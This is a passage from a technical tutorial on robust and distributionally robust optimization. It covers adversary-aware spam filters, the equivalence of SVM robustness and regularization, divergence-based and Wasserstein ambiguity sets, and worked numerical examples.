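The spammer uses the disguise only if it costs less than he gains from getting the message through. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes it manageable.

To account for the spammer's changes, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into the one received, and uses the sum as the probability of seeing that message if it is spam. The spammer makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must bring the message back above the threshold. This quickly rules out most of the possible originals.

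Dalvi and colleagues simulated the attacks on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. These are the errors when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message:

| Attack | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Up to 20 added words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Up to 20 added words | Adversary-aware | **93** | **0** |
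| Up to 200 added characters | Ordinary | 477 | 2 |
| Up to 200 added characters | Adversary-aware | **94** | **0** |
| Up to 20 synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | Adversary-aware | **164** | **1** |

The adversary-aware filter also performed better with penalties of 100 and 1,000, so it did better in all nine comparisons on this collection. But Dalvi and colleagues compared it only with the ordinary naive Bayes filter, which a few added words defeat completely, and not with any regularized classifier.

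The method also lacks a worst-case guarantee. The filter is designed for one predicted behaviour of a spammer whose costs are assumed to be known. The formula assigns probability zero to a spam message that its sender could have disguised at low cost but didn't. The filter would therefore deliver that message, so a spammer could succeed by changing nothing. The assumption that spammers disguise anything that looks like obvious spam also explains the lack of blocked legitimate mail.

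In the simulation where the spammer added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels as the two sides repeatedly took turns. The spammer's favourite innocent words became suspicious, so he stopped adding them, and they came to look innocent again.

### When the two sides can settle

A small game reproduces this cycle. A filter's designer puts weight $w$ on a feature that spam has at strength 1, and the spammer lowers the strength by $\delta$. The designer minimizes $-w(1-\delta)+w^2/2$, where the squared term represents the false alarms that a heavy weight causes. The spammer minimizes $w(1-\delta)+\delta^2/2$, where the squared term represents the work of rewriting. The designer's best reply is $w=1-\delta$ and the spammer's is $\delta=w$. If they take turns, starting from $\delta=0$, $w$ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. But at $w=\delta=\tfrac12$ each choice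 is the best reply to the other, and such a pair is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

By a standard theorem, a game has at least one equilibrium if both players choose from convex, compact sets and each player's cost is continuous in both choices and convex in the player's own. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Dalvi and colleagues' game, because the spammer adds whole words and the filter labels each message as either spam or not. They proved that an equilibrium exists in the special case where each change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open.

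There may also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose a bank and the designer of a mail filter both want the bank's mail delivered. They could settle on either of two phrases as the sign of genuine mail, and each convention would be an equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, found conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium in games where the sender's losses need not be the opposite of the learner's. Uniqueness matters because a designer who prepares for one equilibrium gains little if the senders are playing another.

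In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) derived equilibrium versions of logistic regression and the SVM and tested them on email spam. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they model real people with their own interests. Both sides move at once in the 2012 games. In a 2011 paper, Brückner and Scheffer let the designer commit first and the senders respond, which is also the order of play in distributionally robust optimization.

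### Features that disappear

A minimax designer does not have to guess the opponent's motives. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) assume only that up to $K$ features of each case may become zero after training. Their examples are dead camera pixels and words that disappear from spam.

Suppose two filters both give a spam message a score of 3. The message's three words contribute 2.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the first filter and 1 each in the second. If the most useful word disappears, the scores fall to 0.5 and 2, so the first filter's hinge loss is 0.5 and the second's is still zero.

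In the worst case, example $i$ loses the $K$ features with the largest contributions $y_iw_jx_{ij}$. Let $s_i(w)$ be their sum. The designer solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\{1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i(w),\,0\}$$

where $C$ sets the weight of the errors relative to the penalty. The opponent's problem is Bertsimas and Sim's budget of uncertainty with $\Gamma=K$, and the same duality turns the whole into one quadratic program. Its number of variables is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features, so it suited problems with about a thousand of each.

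Globerson and Roweis compared their classifier with a linear SVM on 12 pairs of handwritten digits and two spam collections, training on only 50 samples per digit and 50 e-mails. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the digits, their classifier's error rose less than the SVM's. On a public spam collection, their classifier did better even with nothing deleted. On mail from one author's mailbox, it did better with up to 20 of the 185 features missing. With more missing, neither method beat always guessing the more common class.

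This is the clearest improvement over a regularized baseline among the methods here. However, Globerson and Roweis chose the settings of both methods on held-out cases with the same deletions as the test cases, and in practice nobody knows in advance how many features will fail. Random failures are also milder than the worst case, and for one pair of digits with 50 random deletions, the best $K$ was only 25. Where sensors fail by chance, minimizing the average loss over random deletions may work better.

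### The opponent inside the support vector machine

The SVM is hard to beat partly because it already protects against an opponent. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an opponent shift the features of the training examples from $x_i$ to $x_i-\delta_i$, with the lengths of all the shifts adding up to at most $c$. If no straight boundary separates the two classes in the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

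$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i\max\{1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),0\}=c\,\|w\|+\sum_i\max\{1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),0\}$$

The right-hand side is the SVM's objective, so the robust and the regularized classifier are the same, and neither can beat the other.

The proof first shows that the left side can't be larger than the right. A shift of length $\|\delta_i\|$ changes an example's score by at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta_i\|$, so it raises the hinge loss by at most that much. All the shifts together add at most $c\|w\|$ to the total loss.

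The opponent can also reach this limit. Since no boundary separates the classes, at least one example is on the wrong side, and its loss rises by one for every unit its score moves in the wrong direction. The opponent uses the entire budget to shift that example along the direction of $w$, which adds exactly $c\|w\|$. For instance, if the weights are 3 and 4, $\|w\|$ is 5, and a budget of 0.2 adds 1 to the loss.

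The penalty stays moderate because the examples share one budget. Earlier robust classifiers gave each example its own limit, as Soyster did for coefficients. To cover everything the shared budget allows, each of $m$ examples needs a limit of $c$, and the penalty can grow to $mc\|w\|$. Xu and colleagues cite this excessive caution to explain why regularized SVMs often did better than such classifiers when the noise was random rather than adversarial. Later work on training neural networks against small changes in each input returned to separate limits.

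The equality is not guaranteed when the kernel separates the training data, as a Gaussian kernel always does if the points are distinct. The SVM's objective is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The shifts also apply to the transformed features rather than the original ones, but Xu and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, protection against these shifts extends to shifts in the original features.

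They also use the opponent to explain why an SVM works on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They treat the test set as a shifted copy of the training set and match each test case with a nearby training example of the same class. The penalty covers the small shift within each pair. The share of test cases without a match shrinks to zero as the data grow, which gives a new proof that SVMs learn successfully from enough data. Later researchers extended the equivalence between robustness and regularization to ambiguity sets based on the Wasserstein distance.

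The result also links the choice of penalty to an assumption about the shifts. The ordinary length $\|w\|$ corresponds to shifts that may be equally large in every direction. If one feature is much noisier than the others, a different norm fits better, which is how Xu and colleagues explain the common practice of rescaling all features to the same variance before training. They suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other to estimate the size and direction of the shifts. An analyst who can say how large the total shift will be on average can use that figure as $c$, the opponent's budget. Otherwise she can choose $c$ by trying several values on held-out cases, which means it comes from the same data as the classifier.

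## Sets made of every modest reweighting of the data

Xu and colleagues' opponent shifts the features of the training examples. The opponent in boosting changes only how much each example counts, but it can do so without limit, so a single example can end up with all the weight. In the 2010s, several groups of operations researchers and statisticians studied an opponent that can reweight the data only modestly.

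These sets are built on the view that the data provide the best guess at the distribution. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013), Hu and Hong take a distribution fitted to past observations as the best guess and guard against every distribution within a fixed distance of it. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues do the same for a finite list of scenarios. In *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (2013), Wang, Glynn and Ye include the distributions under which the observed data would be reasonably likely.

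All three are alternatives to moment sets, which still include implausible distributions no matter how much data the planner has. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a set built around the data has a radius, which she can shrink as she collects more data.

### The price of a reweighting

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine tenths of the cases and 1.0 on the remaining tenth. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19. The opponent multiplies the probability of each case by a weight $w\ge 0$, and the weights must average 1 so that the probabilities still add up to one.

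A *φ-divergence* measures how far such a reweighting goes. It is the average of $\varphi(w)$ under the reference distribution, where φ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$, so leaving the data unchanged costs nothing. The *chi-square* divergence uses $\varphi(w)=(w-1)^2$. (Some papers divide it by two, which changes the meaning of the radius.) The chi-square ball of radius 1 therefore contains every reweighting with

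$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)^2\big]\le 1$$

The opponent puts as much weight as possible on the last tenth. A weight of 4 raises its share to 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is spread over the other nine tenths, giving each a weight of 2/3. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, which is the most the radius allows. The worst-case expected loss is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

### Two numbers in place of a million weights

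With a million cases, the opponent chooses a million weights. Duality reduces the search to two numbers. Write $\ell$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average under the reference distribution. The opponent's problem is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}[w\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}[\varphi(w)]\le\rho$$

Pick any number η and any positive number λ, drop the two conditions, and give the opponent this payoff instead:

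$$\mathbb{E}[w\ell]+\eta\,(1-\mathbb{E}[w])+\lambda\,(\rho-\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w)])$$

If the weights meet the conditions, the second term is zero and the third is at least zero, so the payoff is at least the expected loss. The largest payoff over all weights is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It is also easier to compute, because the payoff equals

$$\lambda\rho+\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[w(\ell-\eta)-\lambda\varphi(w)\big]$$

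and the opponent can now choose the weight of each case separately. Define the *conjugate* of φ as $\varphi^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-\varphi(t)\}$. The most that the opponent can gain from a case with loss $\ell$ is then $\lambda\varphi^*\big((\ell-\eta)/\lambda\big)$. Every choice of λ and η gives an upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{P:\,D_\varphi(P\|\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

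Here $\hat P$ is the reference distribution and $D_\varphi$ is the divergence. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many scenarios. The equality relies on the problem being convex and on $\hat P$ lying strictly inside the ball, which it does whenever ρ is positive.

For the chi-square divergence, $\varphi^*(s)=s+s^2/4$ when $s\ge-2$. With a radius of 1, the expression to minimize in the example becomes

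$$\lambda+0.19+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)^2]}{4\lambda}$$

The best η is the mean, 0.19, which turns the numerator into the variance, 0.0729. The best λ is 0.135, and the total is 0.135 + 0.19 + 0.135 = 0.46, as before.

The decision-maker can now minimize over her decision, λ and η together. If the loss is convex in the decision, the combined problem is convex. For linear problems, Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a chi-square set leads to a conic quadratic program. Later methods handle a few cases at a time.

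### Exponential weights

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses $\varphi(w)=w\log w-w+1$, with conjugate $e^s-1$. Solving for η gives the formula that Hu and Hong derive for discrete and continuous distributions alike:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\ell/\lambda}\big\}$$

The worst distribution weights a case with loss $\ell$ in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. With a radius of 0.311, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.50, so a case with loss 1.0 gets six times the weight of a case with loss 0.1. The last tenth's share is again 0.4 and the loss 0.46.

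These worst-case distributions look less strange than Scarf's, in which demand is either 97 or 398. If the reference distribution is normal and the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, the worst distribution is also normal, with the same covariance and a shifted mean. For a single quantity, the mean shifts by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations.

The exponential weights fail when very large losses are too common. Suppose losses above $R$ have probability $1/R^3$. Drawing only from those losses has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $3\log R$ from the reference distribution. Drawing from them with probability $p$, and from the reference distribution otherwise, has a divergence of at most $3p\log R$, so a radius of 0.01 allows $p=0.01/(3\log R)$. The losses above $R$ average $1.5R$, so this adds about 360 to the expected loss when $R$ is a million and about 240,000 when $R$ is a billion.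 The added loss grows without limit as $R$ increases, so the worst-case loss is infinite however small the radius. Hu and Hong prove that it is finite exactly when $\mathbb{E}\,e^{s\ell}$ is finite for some positive $s$, and they warn that heavy-tailed losses are common in finance. With a finite sample, the worst-case loss cannot exceed the largest recorded loss, but it depends heavily on that one record. With a chi-square ball, the worst-case loss is finite whenever the loss has a finite variance.

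### The worst quarter of cases

A simpler rule caps every weight at $1/\alpha$. It corresponds to a φ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, with conjugate $\max(s,0)/\alpha$. λ then cancels and the dual becomes

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\Big\}$$

This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of cases. The opponent gives the worst cases the maximum weight until their reweighted probability reaches one, and gives the rest zero. For α = 0.25 the maximum weight is 4. In the example, the worst quarter is the tenth of cases with loss 1.0 plus another 15 percent with loss 0.1, so the average is (0.1 + 0.015)/0.25 = 0.46. The formula gives the same result at η = 0.1.

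All three sets give 0.46 because the example has only two loss values, and the opponent has only one share to choose. To see the difference, add a case with a loss of 1.9 that is too rare to affect λ or η:

| Set | Radius or share | Worst-case loss | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1.0 | Weight at loss 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | ρ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Kullback-Leibler | ρ = 0.311 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 4 | 24 |
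| CVaR | α = 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.67 on average | 4 | 4 |

### The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The standard deviation of the losses in the example is $\sqrt{0.0729}=0.27$, so the worst-case loss of 0.46 is exactly the mean plus one standard deviation. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short proof of the general rule for chi-square balls. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Since the weights average 1, the reweighting raises the expected loss by

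$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)(\ell-\bar\ell)\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]}\;\sigma\ \le\ \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$$

The first step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $w=1+\sqrt\rho\,(\ell-\bar\ell)/\sigma$. But weights can't be negative, so the opponent can use these weights only if

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})\le\sigma$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss. In the example, this holds up to a radius of 9, at which point all the weight is on the last tenth and the loss is 1.0.

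If the example is reversed, so that the loss is 1.0 on nine tenths of cases and 0.1 on the last tenth, the mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is still 0.27, but the condition holds only up to a radius of 1/9. At a radius of 1, the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.18, which exceeds every loss in the data, while the true worst case is 1.0. The formula is always an upper bound, and it overshoots when most cases are bad and a few are good.

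For other divergences the rule is an approximation that improves as the radius shrinks. Near $w=1$, any smooth φ whose slope there is zero looks like a multiple of $(w-1)^2$. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, scale φ so that its second derivative at 1 is 2, and set the radius to $\rho/n$ for $n$ observations. They show that

$$\max_{P:\,D_\varphi(P\|\hat P_n)\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\,\sigma+\text{an error that shrinks faster than }\frac1{\sqrt n}$$

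where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution of the sample. For a single decision, the loss must have a finite variance. To minimize over decisions, one needs the error to be small for all of them at once. Duchi and colleagues prove this for independent observations when the set of decisions is closed and bounded and the loss changes at a limited rate as the decision changes. Lam obtained a similar expansion at about the same time for the Kullback-Leibler case.

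The Kullback-Leibler φ has a second derivative of 1 at 1, so the formula doubles its radius. For the original example, the formula gives 0.228 at a radius of 0.01, where the exact answer is 0.230. At a radius of 0.311, it gives 0.40, and the exact answer is 0.46. The formula doesn't cover CVaR with a fixed α, because CVaR's φ is flat around 1.

### A convex substitute for a variance penalty

Statisticians had a reason to want the standard deviation in the objective, because standard bounds on the true expected loss add a multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and a smaller term to the average loss on the sample. A decision that minimizes the average plus the multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ should do better on new cases than one that minimizes only the average. Maurer and Pontil proposed minimizing this sum, but doing so is hard because the standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex. Duchi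 and Namkoong give the example of the loss $|\theta-X|$, where $X$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. As a function of θ, the standard deviation of this loss levels off at $\sqrt2$ once θ is beyond 2, and it has several local minima, so an algorithm that moves downhill can stop at the wrong one.

The worst-case loss avoids this difficulty. The expected value of a convex loss under any fixed distribution is convex in the decision, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Minimizing the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball is therefore a tractable way to penalize the standard deviation.

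Where the worst-case loss and the variance penalty favor different decisions, the worst-case loss makes more sense. Suppose decision A loses 1.0 on every case, and decision B loses 1.0 on nine tenths of cases and 0.1 on the rest. B is never worse than A, but the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.0 for A and 1.18 for B, so the variance penalty favors A. The worst-case loss is 1.0 for both at a radius of 1, and lower for B at any radius below 1/9. The variance penalty treats unusually good outcomes as risk, the same flaw that Li and colleagues found in risk-averse newsvendors.

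The benefit depends on the problem. Duchi and Namkoong give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, where the robust method's excess risk shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, while that of empirical risk minimization (ERM) shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. In classical problems where the statistical model is correct, ERM is already as accurate as possible for large samples, and the robust method adds a bias proportional to $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, the robust classifiers did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

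### Risk aversion and distrust of the probabilities

Finance researchers arrived at worst-case expected losses by another route. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath listed the properties that a sensible measure of risk should have:

- If one decision never loses more than another, its risk is not higher.
- Adding a certain loss of €1 raises the risk by €1.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
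- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Measures with these properties are called *coherent*. Any worst-case expected loss is coherent. It has the last property because the combined position is evaluated under a single distribution, which may not be the worst one for each position separately. Artzner and colleagues, and later Delbaen, proved the converse. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions.

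CVaR is therefore coherent, since it is the largest expected loss over all weights up to $1/\alpha$. The mean plus the standard deviation fails the first property, as decisions A and B show. *Value at risk*, the smallest loss that an investor exceeds with probability at most 5 percent, fails the last property. Suppose two independent loans each default with probability 4 percent. The value at risk of each is zero, but the probability that at least one defaults is 7.8 percent, so the value at risk of the pair is positive.

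Two people with different attitudes can therefore make the same choice. One trusts the data but judges a decision by its average loss over the worst quarter of cases. The other cares only about the overall average but thinks any case might be up to four times as likely as the data suggest. Both minimize CVaR at α = 0.25, so an observer can't infer either person's attitude from their decisions alone.

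Hu and Hong found a similar connection for constraints. Suppose a planner requires her average shortfall, counting surpluses as negative, to be at most zero under every distribution within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 3 of the reference distribution. Then the probability of a positive shortfall under the reference distribution is at most $e^{-3}$, about 5 percent. If it were higher, the reference distribution conditioned on a positive shortfall would lie within that radius, and its average shortfall would be positive.

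They also proved that if the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the decision with the lowest failure probability under the reference distribution is also the robust one. This result has consequences for classifiers.

### Cases that the data don't contain

Gao and Kleywegt (2016) raise the main objection to these sets in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Reweighting only multiplies the probabilities of observed cases, so every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed data gives zero probability to unobserved values. If no more than 30 customers ever came to the bakery in a morning, every distribution in the baker's ball gives 31 customers zero probability, however large the radius. If demand can take any value in a range, the ball also excludes every continuous distribution, possibly including the true one.

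Whether this happens depends on φ. By the standard convention, putting probability $a$ on an unobserved value adds $a$ times the limit of $\varphi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows to the divergence. The limit is infinite for the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences. For the *Burg entropy*, with $\varphi(t)=-\log t+t-1$, it is 1. A Burg ball of radius 0.05 lets the opponent move up to 4.9 percent of the probability anywhere, including to the most extreme values the decision-maker is willing to list. Gao and Kleywegt regard this as a flaw too, since the amount the opponent can move doesn't depend on how extreme the values are.

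Both problems arise because a φ-divergence compares probabilities value by value and ignores how close the values are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph from a poor camera that loses contrast, making black pixels slightly grey and white ones slightly dark. They compared the distribution of grey levels in the recorded image with those of the true image and a third image too dark to show many details. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the recorded image was 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any ball around the recorded distribution that is large enough to contain the true one also contains the dark one.

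The usual reply is that many real changes are reweightings. Suppose the data combine several subpopulations, such as patients from different age groups. If only the groups' shares change and the cases within each group stay as they were, the weight of each case is its group's new share divided by the old one. The office that opened across the road from the bakery likewise changed only the shares of mornings with 10, 20 and 30 customers, all of which had occurred before. A chi-square ball of radius 1.38 around the notebook's shares is just large enough to contain the new distribution. To prepare for every distribution in that ball, the baker makes 20 loaves, which guarantees an expected loss of at most about €16. Her actual expected loss is €14.

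The decision-maker doesn't need to know the groups in advance. Averaging over a group that makes up at least a quarter of the data gives no data point a weight above 4, so the group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR at α = 0.25. In the example, every such group has an average loss of at most 0.46. The resulting decision is more cautious, because the opponent can also pick out bad cases that share nothing except their high losses.

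The reply also requires the data to contain enough cases from each group to measure how well the model does on that group. It doesn't help with Gao and Kleywegt's camera, which changes the value of each pixel but not the number of pixels.

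## Sets that let the data points themselves move

As in Gao and Kleywegt's camera example, most new measurements will not exactly match recorded ones. Tomorrow's temperature or share return will almost never equal a past value, so a decision-maker has reason to prepare for nearby values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) therefore builds the ambiguity set from every distribution that the opponent can reach by moving the probability on the data points a limited average distance. Gao and Kleywegt extend the idea to any reference distribution. Blanchet and Murthy, who developed it independently, also allow the cost of a move to depend on its direction.

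### How far the probability travels

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. When the office opens across the road, the baker's probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 customers change from 80, 15 and 5 percent to 50, 20 and 30 percent. She can turn the first distribution into the second by moving 5 percentage points from 10 customers to 20 and 25 points from 10 to 30. The average distance is 0.05 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.5 customers.

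No plan moves the probability a shorter average distance, because moving it an average distance of $d$ can change average demand by at most $d$, and average demand rises by 5.5 customers, from 12.5 to 18.

In general, a plan specifies the probability $\pi_{ij}\ge0$ that moves from value $z_i$ to value $z'_j$, and the distance is

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|z_i-z'_j\|$$

The amounts that leave each $z_i$ must add up to its probability under $P$, and the amounts that arrive at each $z'_j$ must add up to its probability under $Q$. This is a linear program. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum.

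A *Wasserstein ball* contains every distribution within a given distance of the reference distribution. The opponent can use values that never occurred, but moving probability farther uses more of the radius. Moving one percentage point of mornings from 30 customers to 31 uses 0.01 of the radius, and moving it to 130 customers uses 1. In the camera example, the recorded grey levels are 30.7 away from those of the true image and 84.0 from those of the dark one. A ball with a radius between these distances contains the true distribution and excludes the dark one, which no Kullback-Leibler ball can do.

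### A price for every move

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the data points, each with probability $1/N$, and let ε be the radius. The opponent decides where to send the probability on each data point, and the average distance may not exceed ε. As with reweighting, duality replaces this limit with a price λ for each unit of distance. The data points then no longer compete for a shared budget. Each one goes wherever the loss minus the travel cost is highest:

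$$\max_{Q:\,W(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|\big)\Big\}$$

For any λ ≥ 0, the right side is at least the worst-case loss, because the travel penalty for a plan within the limit is at most λε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the lowest such bound equals the worst-case loss when the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible values form a closed convex set. Gao and Kleywegt prove this equality much more generally, without assuming convexity.

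The formula gives a simple bound. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a loss is the fastest rate at which it changes per unit of distance. At a price of $L$, no move gains more than it costs, so every data point stays where it is and

$$\max_{Q:\,W(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(z_i)+L\varepsilon$$

The baker loses €3 for each customer she turns away and €1 for each unsold loaf, so $L = 3$. With a radius of one customer, her expected loss on 10 loaves is at most €7.50 + €3 = €10.50.

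The bound is exact if the loss is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any value. A convex function that is steep at one point stays at least as steep further along the same direction. The opponent can therefore move any data point far enough that the gain per unit of distance is arbitrarily close to $L$. If the penalty per unit of distance were lower than $L$, the gain minus the penalty could grow without limit, so $L$ is the smallest penalty that gives a finite bound.

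For the baker, a radius of ε adds the same €3ε to the worst-case loss of every option, so she bakes 10 loaves whatever the radius. The robust method gives her a more cautious estimate of her loss but the same decision as ERM. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why decisions based on the plain sample average do surprisingly well in such problems.

The worst distribution can also be strange, or not exist at all. If the baker made 40 loaves, her expected loss on the notebook's shares would be €27.50, and the bound for a radius of one customer is €30.50. The opponent could move one morning in a thousand from 30 customers to 1,030, which adds €2.96. Moving one morning in a million to 1,000,030 adds €2.99996. A rarer and larger crowd always adds more, but no distribution adds the full €3. Gao and Kleywegt show that when a worst distribution exists, there is one in which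 every data point moves as a whole to a single place, except for at most one that splits in two.

Earlier methods for these sets searched for the worst distribution with global optimization, which took a lot of computation and could miss the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's dual reduces many of these problems to linear programs, for example those where the loss is the largest of several linear functions and distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate. The size of the program doesn't depend on the radius.

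### Logistic regression

For a case with features $x$ and class $y$ (+1 or −1), logistic regression has the loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s=y\,\beta\cdot x$ is the score and $\beta$ holds the weights. The loss changes by at most 1 per unit of score. How much a shift in the features can change the score depends on how we measure the shift. With weights 3 and −4, a shift of Euclidean length 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If we instead measure a shift by the largest change in any one feature, a shift of size 0.1 can move both features by 0.1 and change the score by up to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the features is therefore the Euclidean length of $\beta$ in the first case and the sum of its absolute weights in the second. In general it is the *dual norm* $\|\beta\|_*$.

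If the opponent can move the features but not the classes, the worst-case loss is therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\beta\cdot x_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$$

This is logistic regression with a standard penalty on the weights, and the size of the penalty is the radius of the ball. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, derive it as the special case κ = ∞ of a model in which the opponent can also change a point's class, which counts as κ units of distance. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) treats other classification losses in the same way. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that setting κ to infinity, and so ruling out changes of class, assumes that the features determine the class and that every recorded class is correct, which is rarely plausible.

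For finite κ, the worst-case loss has an additional term. Changing the class of a case with score $s$ raises its loss by exactly $s$, because $\log(1+e^{s})-\log(1+e^{-s})=s$. The opponent does this when $s$ exceeds the price λκ, so the average loss rises by

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\{0,\ y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i-\lambda\kappa\}$$

At λ = 2 and κ = 1, a case with a score of 5 adds 3 to this sum. The term discourages the model from being extremely confident about any training example, since the example's label might be wrong. This goes a small way towards addressing Huber's concern with bad data, and the usual penalty has no comparable term.

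The dual also handles losses that jump, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. The opponent then moves the correct cases nearest the boundary first. If a tenth of all messages are classified correctly but lie 0.5 from the boundary, a radius of 0.02 lets the opponent push 0.02/0.5 = 4 percent of the probability across it, which raises the error rate by 4 percentage points. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use linear programs to compute such upper limits on the error rate and matching lower limits.

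### The square-root lasso

The same approach fails for squared errors if the radius limits the average distance. With a single data point at 0 and the loss $z^2$, the opponent can move probability ε/ρ to the value ρ. The average distance is ε, but the expected loss is ερ, which grows without limit as ρ increases. The usual solution is to limit the average *squared* distance to ε², so that long moves use up disproportionately more of the limit.

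Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, show that one such set leads to the square-root lasso. This is a regression that minimizes the root mean squared error plus a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, a penalty that tends to set many weights to zero. The opponent shifts the features of case $i$ but not its outcome, and we measure a shift by the largest change in any feature. A shift of size $t_i$ then changes the prediction error $e_i$ by at most $t_i\|\beta\|_1$, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of absolute weights. Root mean squares obey the triangle inequality, so

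$$\max_Q\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\beta\cdot x)^2\big]}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Ne_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1$$

The opponent reaches this limit by shifting each case in proportion to its error. If the weights are 2 and −1 and two cases have errors of 1 and 7, the root mean squared error is 5 and $\|\beta\|_1$ is 3. A radius of 0.5 allows shifts of 0.1 and 0.7, which raise the errors to 1.3 and 9.1. The root mean squared error is then 6.5, which equals 5 + 0.5 × 3.

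### Portfolios and handwritten digits

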